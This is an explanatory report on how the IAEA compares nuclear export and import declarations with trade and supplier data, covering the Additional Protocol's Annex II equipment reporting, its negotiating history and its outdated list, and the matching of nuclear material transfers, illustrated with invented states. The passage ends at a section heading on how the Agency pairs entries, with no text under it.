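# Reconciling nuclear export and import declarations with supplier and trade data

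## What states report about nuclear trade, and why two reports are compared

Governments report part of their nuclear trade to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. To reconcile these reports, IAEA analysts compare the exporting state's report with the importing state's, then check both against customs statistics, suppliers' information and intelligence. If the records disagree, the cause may be a typing error or a purchase that a government wanted to hide, and the analysts have to work out which.

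The Agency is better known for its field work, which came to nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors mainly visit places that a state has declared, but a record of a sale can lead them to ask about an undeclared one.

### One sale, four sets of records

In an invented example, a company in Arland sells goods to a factory in Bessia that makes reactor fuel. The order has three lines: nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium, 5,000 zirconium tubes to hold the finished fuel, and 20 pressure transducers, which are sensors that turn gas pressure into an electrical signal. All of it travels on one ship. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and both have promised by treaty not to acquire them.

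Four parties now hold some record of the sale. Arland's state authority, the office that collects safeguards reports and sends them to the IAEA, knows that the uranium has left. Bessia's state authority knows that it has arrived. Customs officers in both ports see all three lines of the order, but only as product codes, weights and values, and they assume the tubes are ordinary ones unless someone has told them otherwise. The seller knows the most, including the drawings, serial numbers, price, delivery address and what the buyer said the goods were for, but it sends none of this to the IAEA.

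Two agreements determine what Arland and Bessia must report to the IAEA. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 requires of every member without nuclear weapons, a state places all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. Arland must therefore report the uranium it exports, and Bessia must report receiving it. (The nuclear-weapon states have made separate reporting pledges.) The tubes contain no uranium, so they fall instead under the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that follows a model text of 1997 and gives the IAEA more information and wider access. If Arland has a protocol in force, it must report the tubes in its next quarterly declaration, because tubes of this kind appear in Annex II, the protocol's list of equipment and non-nuclear material. If Bessia also has a protocol in force, it has to confirm the import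 only when the IAEA asks.

Neither government has to report the transducers, because of how suppliers drew up their control lists. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, by Goodman and Stern of the US State Department and Brookhaven National Laboratory, recounts that history. The NPT forbids its members to supply a state without nuclear weapons with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) unless safeguards apply to that material. In 1974 a group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, published a list of what the phrase covered. It is called the Trigger List because selling an item on it triggers the demand for safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a second and stricter group of exporters, published a slightly broader version in 1978 that also covered plants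 for converting natural uranium. Below, "Trigger List" means the Nuclear Suppliers Group's version, and Annex II is an old copy of it.

A pressure transducer is a dual-use item, meaning that both a fuel plant and a business with no nuclear work can use it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has separate guidelines for such items, under which members should refuse to sell them for nuclear fuel work outside safeguards or for any weapons effort. Arland's licensing office may well hold a file on the 20 transducers. But most dual-use items are not on Annex II, and a licence file is a national record.

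Even for Trigger List goods, the original treaty rule created no record at the IAEA. The exporter had to obtain an assurance from the importer that safeguards would apply, but, as Goodman and Stern point out, nobody had to tell the Agency.

### The four possible outcomes

For any one transfer, each of the two states either reports it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| Who reports the transfer | What analysts find when they compare declarations | What may explain it |
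|---|---|---|
| Both states | A pair of entries, which may still differ in quantity, date or description | An ordinary declared sale; a clerical error; part of the goods lost or diverted on the way |
| Exporting state only | An export with no matching import | A late or missing import report; goods still at sea; an importer with no duty to report; a concealed purchase |
| Importing state only | An import with no matching export | An oversight by the exporter; the wrong country of origin; an exporter with no duty to report; a concealed sale |
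| Neither state | Nothing | No transfer took place; no rule required a report; both states left it out |

Comparing declarations can reveal the first three outcomes, but how useful each is as a clue depends on the goods. If Arland reports the uranium and Bessia does not, the gap needs explaining, because Bessia was required to report the import. If Arland reports the tubes, however, it is normal for Bessia not to, because Bessia has to report that import only when the Agency asks. Analysts then have no second entry to compare until they request one, so choosing which imports to ask about becomes part of the method.

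Under the same rule, equipment seldom falls in the third row, because an importer that volunteers nothing will rarely be the only party to report a purchase of tubes. Such a case would have to come to light indirectly, for example if an inspector at Bessia's factory noticed foreign-made tubes that no exporter had declared. Nuclear material can fall in the third row, often for a mundane reason. When goods pass through a third country, the two authorities may disagree about where the shipment began.

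In the fourth row, neither state has declared anything, so there is nothing to compare. The transducers lawfully went undeclared, but a secret sale of centrifuge parts that both governments had agreed to hide would appear in the same row, as would every case in which no sale took place. An analyst with only the two sets of declarations cannot tell these cases apart. That requires a record from another source, such as a customs entry, a manufacturer's report of an odd enquiry, or a document passed on by an intelligence service. Goodman and Stern give a simple example, in which open trade data indicate a nuclear-related export that the exporting state's declaration omits. The IAEA would treat that as an inconsistency to resolve.

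The Agency has also occasionally used outside records to work out when a state started or stopped an activity, by placing declared exports and other trade and procurement data on a timeline. Some of these timelines have contradicted what it had heard from other sources.

### When agreement between records is evidence

Whether a matched pair shows that a transfer happened as described depends on where the two entries came from. Suppose the seller's invoice lists 5,000 tubes when the crates hold 6,000. Arland's authority copies 5,000 from the export paperwork. When the IAEA asks, Bessia's authority telephones the factory, where staff read 5,000 from their copy of the invoice. Customs officers on both sides have entered the same figure. The four records agree, but all of them come from the invoice. Counting the tubes on arrival would have provided independent evidence, as would the seller's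 production log, if staff kept it before anyone had a reason to falsify the invoice.

An example shows how much independence matters for the fourth row. There are 100 real transfers of uranium, and each state fails to report one in ten.

- If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both states report 81 transfers. The exporter alone reports 9 and the importer alone reports 9. The chance that both miss the same one is 0.1 × 0.1, so a single transfer escapes entirely. Analysts have 18 mismatches to chase.
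- If one cause lies behind every failure, such as a seller who misdescribes the goods to both governments, both states report 90 transfers and both miss the same 10. Analysts find no mismatches at all.

The second set of declarations has a lower rate of mismatches but omits ten times as many transfers. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think the two states compiled their reports separately. Most real pairs of records will fall between these two cases.

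Two records can be independent because the people who made them had different interests, as well as because the records have separate origins. A customs officer who wants to collect the right duty has no stake in hiding a centrifuge programme, and a seller who wants to be paid will usually keep an honest count of what was shipped, however the export form describes it. These motives can cause other distortions (an importer may understate a price to save on duty), but they are unlikely to match those introduced by a government trying to conceal a programme. A customs entry or an exporter's record can therefore be useful even when it is cruder than a safeguards declaration.

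When the IAEA evaluates a state, Goodman and Stern write, it reviews the available information first source by source and then all together, taking account of how reliable and detailed each source is. Reading the sources separately first is useful because an analyst who already knows what the declaration contains may see agreement in a trade record vague enough to fit several accounts. Disagreement is informative even when neither source is very good, because if two records of the same shipment give different quantities, at least one is wrong or they measure different things.

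### From a failed proposal to a binding rule

This comparison was not possible for equipment until the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA investigators in Iraq found how much a secret nuclear programme had relied on imports of both dual-use goods and Trigger List items. Existing safeguards had not been designed to detect this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021), a non-profit group in Washington, explains that these safeguards let the IAEA inspect only declared facilities and materials, and only certain areas of those facilities.

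In February 1992 the IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, proposed making the reporting of nuclear exports mandatory and having the reports verified. The proposal went to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency's work between annual conferences. The Board's reaction led the Secretariat to scale back its plan. In June it made two proposals for universal reporting, one for nuclear material and one for equipment and non-nuclear material, and neither included verification. Judging by their titles, both still covered imports as well as exports, so the two sides' reports could have been compared for reactors and centrifuges as well as for uranium.

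The Board would not endorse a universal duty even in this form, but according to Goodman and Stern, many of its members were willing to report voluntarily. In February 1993 the Board therefore endorsed a Voluntary Reporting Scheme. It adopted the Trigger List as the list of equipment to report, though only "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience", and kept the right to approve any changes. The Board presumably chose this wording so that it could use the suppliers' list without endorsing the suppliers' group. It has since amended the scheme's list only twice, in December 1994 and in March 1996, the second time to adjust the specification of nuclear-grade graphite.

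A voluntary scheme makes reports harder to compare because the reason for a missing report is often unclear. A participant that files nothing may have exported nothing or may simply not have filed yet, and the lack of a report from a non-participant gives no information about its trade. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, praised the scheme in October 1997 but conceded that it was limited because it was voluntary and not all states took part.

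By then a wider reform effort called Programme 93+2 had produced a binding alternative, the model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. States negotiating the protocol adopted the voluntary scheme's equipment list as Annex II with relatively little debate. The protocol requires states to report exports of listed equipment every quarter, but to confirm imports only on request. That duty to confirm is all that remains of the Secretariat's 1992 proposal that both exporting and importing states report equipment transfers. Blix also saw a domestic benefit, since a government that must declare its exports needs some system of export control, if only to know what is entering and leaving the country.

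The voluntary scheme never formally ended. In its safeguards report for 2022, the Secretariat still counted 35 states and the European Union as committed to it, but few had submitted anything. Goodman and Stern infer that compulsory reporting under the protocol has replaced it. This is a good explanation for why a state with a protocol would not report voluntarily, since it would be filing the same exports twice. It does not explain a lack of reports from a state without a protocol, which has no other standing arrangement for reporting equipment exports to the Agency.

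### The states outside the protocol

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives the last full official count of states with safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements; the other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The remaining 47 states had no protocol in force.

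The number has since risen to at least 146. In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the EU congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol into force that year. Both countries were new to safeguards, so their addition does not reduce the group of 47.

Algeria, one of that group, signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. Iran signed in December 2003, and in a November 2025 resolution the IAEA Board (2025) was still calling on it to implement the text in full. Syria has no protocol in force either, and in 2026 the EU urged it to conclude one without delay. Others object on principle. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, Brazil sees the protocol as a voluntary measure that should not become the standard for IAEA safeguards.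 Brazil has a point legally, because each state decides whether to conclude a protocol, and the text binds only once it is in force.

These states do not have to report equipment exports to the IAEA or declare their manufacture of items such as centrifuge rotor tubes. The IAEA cannot use a protocol to make them confirm an import, and it lacks the protocol's right of complementary access, which would let inspectors visit the place where imported equipment is supposed to be. Most of these states still report their nuclear material. Coverage is weakest in 13 states that had an outdated small quantities protocol in mid-2025. This is an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material, and its original text suspends even the initial report on what material the state has. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about those 13 states.

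When a state with an Additional Protocol declares an export to a state without one, the Agency learns something about the buyer that the buyer had no duty to disclose. Goodman and Stern count this among the main uses of export reporting. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has not signed an Additional Protocol, as *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November. If the planned agreement with Washington takes effect, American companies may sell it reactor equipment. The United States has a protocol in force and would ordinarily have to declare Annex II exports, so analysts would have the seller's report of each transfer. They could ask Riyadh for its own record, but Riyadh would have no duty under a protocol to supply it.

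The gap is wider where the seller has no protocol either. Argentina supplied Saudi Arabia's one research reactor, which was complete but not yet fuelled when the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) described it in August. Argentina does not appear on the IAEA list of protocols at the end of 2024. The reactor was public knowledge, and Argentina was free to report the equipment voluntarily, but neither government had a duty under a protocol to declare it. A less public sale between the two countries could fall in the fourth row of the table without either breaking a reporting rule.

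## Declaring exports and confirming imports of Annex II equipment

Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) covers equipment transfers. For each export of an Annex II item, the exporting state reports the item's identity, quantity, intended location of use in the receiving state, and export date to the IAEA. The report is due within 60 days of the end of the calendar quarter. If the IAEA asks the importing state for confirmation, that state has 60 days from the date of the request to respond.

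### Deciding whether an item is on the list

Arland's state authority first has to determine whether the goods are on Annex II, which is 42 pages long and has seven categories.

| Annex II category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactors and their equipment | Control rods |
| 2. Non-nuclear materials for reactors | Nuclear-grade graphite |
| 3. Plants that reprocess used fuel | Machines that chop up used fuel |
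| 4. Fuel fabrication plants | Equipment that seals nuclear material inside its metal cladding |
| 5. Plants that separate uranium isotopes | Centrifuge rotor tubes |
| 6. Plants that make heavy water | Towers in which water and hydrogen sulphide exchange deuterium |
| 7. Uranium conversion plants | Systems that turn uranium ore concentrate into uranium trioxide |

Some items are on the list only above a certain quantity. Zirconium tubes for reactors are included if they total more than 500 kg in 12 months. A fuel tube weighs roughly 0.4 kg, so the 5,000 in Arland's order come to about two tonnes, and Arland has to report them. The threshold for reactor graphite is 30 tonnes to any one country in 12 months.

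Sample declarations in the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) illustrate the graphite rule. The fictional state of Ruritania ships 34 tonnes to a customer in June 2001 and another 21 tonnes in November. The November shipment is below the limit on its own, but Ruritania must still declare it because its 12-month total has reached 55 tonnes. Each exporting state counts only its own shipments, so a buyer could order 25 tonnes from each of two countries without either exporting government having to report anything.

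Most of the equipment entries cover only items "especially designed or prepared" for a nuclear purpose, which is harder to judge than a weight. A rotor tube, for example, is the thin-walled cylinder that spins inside a gas centrifuge to separate uranium isotopes. Annex II specifies a diameter of 75 to 400 mm, a wall no thicker than 12 mm, and a material with a high ratio of strength to density, such as certain steels and aluminium alloys. If a company in Arland makes aluminium tubes for hydraulic cylinders that meet all these criteria, the tubes still do not belong on the declaration, because the company did not design or prepare them for centrifuges. An official needs to see the drawings, the tolerances and the customer's order to establish this, and the seller holds most of that evidence.

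Negotiators argued over this test. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) recounts that Belgium wanted to limit reporting to items especially designed or prepared for nuclear uses. The United States objected that this wording depended on what the exporting country intended or believed, and preferred technical parameters. Annex II uses both approaches. The rotor tube entry combines a purpose with measurements, while the control rod entry has no measurements. A note on graphite leaves the exporting government to decide whether a shipment is for reactor use. Two governments acting in good faith could therefore classify the same product differently, and only one would report it.

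To help with classification, the US nuclear security agency and the IAEA developed the AP Declaration Helper, a program that takes officials through yes-or-no questions. *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017) advises authorities to record the "no" answers too, so that they can later explain why they left something out.

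The same team describes finding the relevant activities as one of the most daunting tasks. An authority may keep good accounts of the fuel in a research reactor but never have heard of a private company that makes components for nuclear plants. Kovacic and colleagues recommend regular searches of company websites, trade publications and local news. The searches are worth the effort because an overlooked exporter leaves no entry for the IAEA to query.

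### Filling in the export entry

The IAEA's guidelines are only advice, but nearly all the states that had filed declarations before 2004 followed them, so entries from different states can be compared. A heading identifies the state, the declaration number and the quarter. Each entry below it has its own number and gives the Annex II paragraph, which for rotor tubes is 5.1.1(b). The description should be detailed enough to identify the goods, with dimensions, material, serial numbers and the manufacturer's name and address where these apply. Quantity is the number of items for equipment and the weight for materials. The location is the name and address of the organisation that will use the goods. The date should be a single day, with a comment if no single day describes the export.

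A state that exported nothing should still file a declaration marked "Nothing to declare". A US Department of Energy summary of state obligations also lists these null declarations. They are clearer than a missing report under the voluntary scheme because the state asserts that it exported nothing, and the IAEA can check that claim against other records.

Under these deadlines, information can reach the IAEA months after a shipment. If goods leave Arland on 1 January, the declaration is due on 30 May. Even if the IAEA asks Bessia for confirmation that day, the answer may not arrive until 29 July, nearly seven months after the shipment.

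Governments need part of this time to collect data from companies. A US government guide for certain nuclear sites, the *AP Handbook for Sites* (2011), gives exporters 15 days after the end of the quarter to report, which leaves officials about 45 days to compile the national declaration. A site has 30 working days (about six weeks) from the regulator's notice to confirm an import.

### Why importers answer only when asked

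The Secretariat's early drafts of the protocol were broader, covering export licences and, where the information was available, actual exports and imports. The first two drafts also included dual-use equipment, if the Board chose to specify any.

The eventual rule resembles a 1992 European Community proposal. Many countries did not license equipment imports, so their governments had no ready source for an import report. The Community suggested that reporting be based on exporters' licensing records, and that the IAEA could then ask the receiving country to confirm delivery.

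When negotiations began in 1996, Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain wanted to drop import reporting, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The United States, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and several others wanted to keep it. Austria argued that the Agency would need to know what happened to items after they arrived. The United States then suggested that states provide the information on request, and by January 1997 Germany and other countries supported a duty to confirm imports on request. Austria, Australia and the Czech Republic still wanted the words "upon request" removed. China pointed out that an approved export licence does not prove that anything was shipped, and the final text covers actual exports.

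The exporting state has no duty to tell the importing government about a shipment, although doing so would make confirmation easier, according to the negotiating record. Bessia's authority may therefore first hear of a delivery from the IAEA.

### Matching an export to its confirmation

Suppose Arland sends 400 rotor tubes to an enrichment plant in Bessia on 12 May 2026. The quarter ends on 30 June, so Arland's declaration is due by 29 August. When it arrives, an analyst compares the entry with Bessia's declared nuclear programme, checking whether Bessia has declared an enrichment plant at that address and whether such a plant could use 400 tubes.

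If questions remain, the IAEA can ask Bessia to confirm the import. It does not do this for every entry, because the protocol calls for a "specific request" and bars the Agency from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically". In its request, the Agency names Arland, gives the description, quantity and location Arland declared, and asks for the actual date of import.

| Field | Arland's export entry | Bessia's reply |
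|---|---|---|
| Reference | Arland, declaration 31, entry 2 | Arland 31-2 |
| Annex II paragraph | 5.1.1(b) | 5.1.1(b) |
| Identity | Steel rotor tubes, 150 mm in diameter, serial numbers AR-0001 to AR-0400, made by Arland Precision, 8 Mill Lane, Arland City | Same description and serial numbers |
| Quantity | 400 items | 400 items |
| Location of intended use | Bessia Enrichment Company, 5 Harbour Road, Port Bess | Same address, Building 3 |
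| Date | Exported 2026-05-12 | Received 2026-06-20 |

Bessia's reply can be matched to the right export because it cites Arland's name, declaration number and entry number. The other fields show whether the two states agree. The two dates differ by 39 days because the tubes were in transit for that time.

This reply is weaker evidence of delivery than it looks. The IAEA has already told Bessia what Arland reported, so Bessia only has to supply the date of arrival. An official could copy the rest without anyone opening a crate. A request that left out the quantity would be a better test, but the article asks the importer to confirm information from another state, and it is hard to confirm a figure without seeing it.

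The reply is valuable mainly for the address it contains. Once Bessia has identified a location in a confirmation, the IAEA can request complementary access there to resolve a question or inconsistency. Inspectors may then look at the equipment, take environmental samples and examine shipping records. Arland's entry does not provide this basis for requesting access to the location in Bessia. This is probably why the IAEA guidelines call for replies specific enough to support an access request. The US confirmation form calls for the building and, if necessary, the room.

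The import rule originally contained a drafting mistake. The 1997 text required a state to confirm information provided "in accordance with paragraph (a) above", but paragraph (a) deals with a state's own exports. A correction sheet, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), changed this to information provided "by another State". Under the corrected wording, the other state does not need to have a protocol, so the IAEA could ask Bessia about an export that a state without one had reported voluntarily.

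### How honest entries fail to match

Part shipments can easily lead to errors in declarations. Suppose Arland's company sends 250 of the tubes in May and the other 150 in July. Arland should report the two shipments in separate quarters. If an official copies the figure of 400 from the contract into the first declaration, Bessia may truthfully confirm 250, and 150 tubes will seem to be missing. The next declaration may then list those 150 as a new export. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the mistake, because Arland would have listed the same 150 numbers twice.

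Corrections can also cause tubes to be counted twice. A state that changes an entry should resubmit the whole entry with a reference to the original. Without the reference, a corrected entry for 400 tubes looks like a second shipment of 400.

Goods that travel through a third country raise a different problem. Suppose a trader in Corvia buys the tubes and sells them on to Bessia. If Arland knows the final user, it gives the address in Bessia, and the IAEA knows which government to ask. If Arland knows only the trader, it names Corvia, whose authority may reply that the tubes arrived and left again. Corvia must then declare its own export if it has a protocol in force. It is less clear what Corvia should do about a crate that merely changes ships in its port, because the protocol does not define "export". Arland and Corvia might both report the same tubes.

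The location field can also be wrong when the buyer is not the user. The US export form has a space for the importing company, but its instructions ask for the address where the items will be used. When a plant buys through an agent, the company is the agent and the address should be the plant's. If Arland enters the agent's office instead, Bessia may reply "not received" or confirm the tubes at another address. The same mismatch would appear if the buyer had lied to the seller about the tubes' destination. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a wrong address is a careless mistake until Bessia has explained where the tubes are. The IAEA can write to either state for clarification.

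A sale of machinery may produce no entries. Rotor tube makers typically use flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled cylinders. Goodman and Stern note that the Nuclear Suppliers Group classes these machines as dual-use items. Like the transducers, a flow-forming machine can go from Arland to Bessia undeclared. But if Bessia has a protocol and uses the machine to make rotor tubes, it must declare this work every year under Annex I, the protocol's list of 15 nuclear-related activities. The IAEA could then learn about the tube-making without knowing about the machine.

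Some errors come from the forms. The IAEA asks for dates in year-month-day order, but the US export form uses month-day-year. An export on 12 May is entered as 05-12, which readers in many countries would take for 5 December. The form also has a box marked "Tons", which could be read as metric tons or as American short tons of 907 kg. A shipment of 32 short tons of graphite weighs 29 metric tons and falls below the reporting limit, but 32 metric tons would exceed it.

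The samples in the IAEA guidelines contain errors. One describes a copper vapour laser as a "Cooper vapor laser", so a search for "copper" would miss it. Another puts an import confirmation on the same form as a quarter's exports, although the instructions call for a separate declaration. It also gives the reference as only "4-1", without the name of the exporting state, which the instructions require. Many states will have a declaration numbered 4, so an importer that copied this sample would omit the detail most needed to match the confirmation to the export.

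The Agency urges states to file electronically, partly to reduce copying errors. In 2016 it released Protocol Reporter 3, software in which plant operators can draft entries for the state authority to review. This helps with format and workflow, but it cannot verify the address a buyer gave.

### Exports that some protocols leave out

Some states that have a protocol also leave some exports unreported, because their protocol is worded more narrowly than the model. Under the European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999), which covers the Union's members without nuclear weapons, each state reports exports "out of the Community", meaning the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). A member state has to confirm an import only if the information came from a state outside the Community.

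If a Dutch company sends rotor tubes to Germany, neither government has to declare the transfer under this article. If Arland sends tubes to the Netherlands, the Dutch authority may have to confirm that they arrived, but the owner could later move them to Spain without a new report. The address in the confirmation would then be out of date.

Other reporting fills part of this gap. Each of these states declares its rotor tube manufacturing every year under Annex I, so the IAEA should know who makes the tubes. Any declared enrichment plant that installs them is under safeguards. But the IAEA has no routine record of equipment moving between member states, which would matter most if someone diverted the equipment on its way to a legitimate user.

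The nuclear-weapon states' protocols have different limits. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2018), Britain reports only exports to states without nuclear weapons and confirms only imports that such states have reported. Britain would therefore not report a sale of reactor equipment to France. France already has nuclear weapons, so it would gain little by hiding the purchase. The risk is that France resells the equipment to another country, because the IAEA would then depend on France to report that sale.

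The United States accepted the model text but added a provision to exclude information of national security significance, as Kovacic and colleagues explain. India's draft protocol, which Arms Control Law (2014) reproduced, has its own equipment list corresponding to Annex II and its own article on amending it, so a change to the model's list might require a separate change to India's.

### A list from 1995

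Even a state that reports everything on Annex II is working from an old list, though sources disagree about how old. Goodman and Stern identify it with the Trigger List of April 1994, and Rosenthal and colleagues with the version of October 1995. A footnote in the annex identifies it as the list for the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, including the Board's later amendments. The last amendment, the graphite change of March 1996, came from the October 1995 Trigger List. October 1995 is therefore the better date for the finished text, although most of it was already in the 1994 version.

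The Nuclear Suppliers Group has kept revising its own list. Government specialists in its Technical Experts Group draft entries for new technologies and discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from the Vienna research centre VCDNP. Member governments then adopt changes by consensus at a yearly meeting. The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts these changes on its website and sends the IAEA a consolidated version every three years. The latest version, which the IAEA published on 21 April 2026, contains decisions from 2023 to 2025, according to slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) prepared for an event at that year's NPT review conference. It is Revision 15 of the guidelines that contain the Trigger List, while Annex II corresponds to Revision 2.

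If the suppliers added an item after 1995, an exporter may need a licence and an assurance of safeguards before selling it, yet have no duty to declare the sale to the IAEA. Conversely, if the suppliers drop an item that remains on Annex II, states with protocols must keep reporting exports that the suppliers no longer control. Goodman and Stern expect Annex II to fall further behind as companies develop small modular reactors, other new reactor types and advanced fuel cycles.

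The negotiators expected the list to become outdated, and Article 16.b lets the Board update it. Once someone proposes an amendment, the Board sets up a working group of experts, which any IAEA member state may join. The group then advises the Board, probably by consensus, as such bodies usually do. Its advice has no legal force until the Board adopts it. An amendment takes effect four months after adoption and does not need approval from individual states.

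This procedure was a compromise. Spain wanted the IAEA's full membership to approve amendments as well, and Egypt wanted each state to have a say over changes that would bind it. Belgium, which was not always on the Board, suggested the open group of experts. It hoped to avoid an "à la carte" protocol, in which states could end up with different lists.

By mid-2023, 26 years after the Board approved the model protocol, nobody had formally proposed amending either annex. Goodman and Stern think the delay itself has become an obstacle, because a process that negotiators meant to be simple now looks like a major undertaking. Most of the activities in Annex I are defined by reference to numbered entries in Annex II, so experts who replaced one list would also have to check the other line by line.

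The politics of updating Annex II may be harder. In 1993 the developing countries of the Group of 77 insisted on separating use of the suppliers' list from approval of the suppliers' group. Many developing states still object to export controls as an infringement of their right to peaceful nuclear technology. China proposed three UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject, which the Assembly adopted with growing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024 (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, 2025). Updating Annex II would mean asking many of the same governments to accept a newer version of the suppliers' list. In a working group that decides by consensus, a few objectors could delay the update for a long time.

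To prepare for an update, Goodman and Stern suggest that the Secretariat could explain what effect it would have, and supplier governments could assess whether the old list leaves significant gaps in what the IAEA learns about nuclear trade. The Board could also revive the Voluntary Reporting Scheme and update its list first, since it can do so without using Article 16.b. That would provide some practical experience with newer entries, but only from the states that chose to report.

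## Matching shipments and receipts of nuclear material

Because both Arland and Bessia must report their uranium trade, the IAEA should receive one entry for the shipment and another for the receipt. IAEA staff call the pairing of these entries transit matching. States report hundreds of thousands of transfers a year, so the Agency first tries to match them with software. The software works well for transfers inside a country but has failed to match most of those that cross a border.

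### What each side reports

Arland's state authority records the departure of its nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium in an inventory change report, which lists what has entered or left a material balance area. A material balance area is a declared area, often a whole plant, whose operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Each line of the report describes one batch, which the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) defines as a portion of material that an operator handles as a unit and describes with a single set of measurements. A batch may be one cylinder or several.

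The technical arrangements that accompany each safeguards agreement set the reporting deadlines. Under the model text, the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. If the uranium leaves Arland on 12 May and reaches Bessia on 20 June, Arland has until 30 June to report it and Bessia has until 30 July. So the IAEA may not have both entries until eleven weeks after the shipment, even if both states report on time.

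Larger transfers also require advance notice. The threshold is one effective kilogram, a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. If Arland's uranium is 4% enriched, the shipment comes to 9,000 × 0.04², or 14.4 effective kilograms, and needs notice. Natural uranium reaches the threshold at ten tonnes.

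Arland's notice must reach the IAEA two weeks before the plant prepares the uranium for shipment, and Bessia's at least seven days before anyone unpacks it. Dividing a large order does not avoid the rule, because smaller shipments to or from the same country count together if they are expected to pass the threshold within three months. Governments pass the duty on to companies. For example, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires exporters to notify it of such shipments to states without nuclear weapons, and counts together shipments planned within any 90 days.

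The notice specifies where and when inspectors can examine the material. They may measure it before it leaves and seal the containers to show whether anyone opens them on the way. The measurement gives the Agency a figure independent of the seller and the buyer. Smaller transfers need no notice but still require an inventory change report, as did the natural uranium that Iran imported in 1991 without reporting it.

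Until Bessia reports the receipt, Arland also has an open item in its accounts. Under paragraph 12 of *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, the Agency ends safeguards on exported material in the exporting state only when the receiving state has taken responsibility for it. Until then, the IAEA keeps the uranium on an export account in Arland's name, which gives Arland's officials a reason to find out why a receipt is missing.

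### Lighter rules for uranium concentrate

Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. Uranium concentrate, the powder that mills produce from ore, is usually not yet that pure. Paragraph 34 of the same template sets simpler rules for it. A state that exports concentrate to a state without nuclear weapons reports the quantity, composition and destination, and a state that imports it reports the quantity and composition.

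The import rule does not require the buyer to name the supplier, so reported imports can be hard to match with reported exports. Suppose Bessia buys 40 tonnes from Arland and 40 from Corvia, but reports imports of only 70 tonnes. Analysts can see that 10 tonnes are missing, but unless Bessia has volunteered more detail, they may not know which shipment to ask about. The export rule also does not cover sales to nuclear-weapon states, which have most of the large commercial plants that purify concentrate.

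Neither rule applies to uranium for specifically non-nuclear purposes, such as ceramics. The Additional Protocol covers part of this trade. Under the European Union version, states report non-nuclear exports from and imports into the Community once they exceed 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium in a year. For imports, they also report the material's current location and intended use, which inspectors could check.

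### The nuclear-weapon states' pledges

The five nuclear-weapon states do not have comprehensive safeguards agreements, so their duties to report trade in nuclear material are narrower. For example, under the protocol text published by the UK Government (2024), Britain must report exports of more than ten tonnes of uranium concentrate and similar material to states without nuclear weapons. All five have also voluntarily promised to report some of their trade. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote to the IAEA in July 1974, France followed in February 1984 and China in November 1991, according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. People in the field call these pledges INFCIRC/207, after the document number of the letters.

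The pledges matter because so much of the trade involves these countries. Joseph Nardi, who headed the Agency's safeguards data-processing section, wrote in *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares* (1986) that the nuclear-weapon states volunteered the information because they took part in most international transfers, as sender or receiver. The United States alone has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, according to Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues in *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (2018). If these states reported nothing, analysts would have only the other country's entry for many of the largest shipments.

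In a letter included in the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (1991), China promised to report exports of more than one effective kilogram to states without nuclear weapons for peaceful purposes. It would normally do so at least ten days ahead, then confirm the actual quantity and date promptly after shipment. It also promised to report imports above the same threshold if the material had been under IAEA safeguards in the exporting country immediately beforehand. The pledge leaves out smaller shipments and exports to other nuclear-weapon states. The letter lists the companies involved and the composition and quantity of the material, but does not mention batch names, which the Agency's software needs.

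### How the Agency pairs the entries

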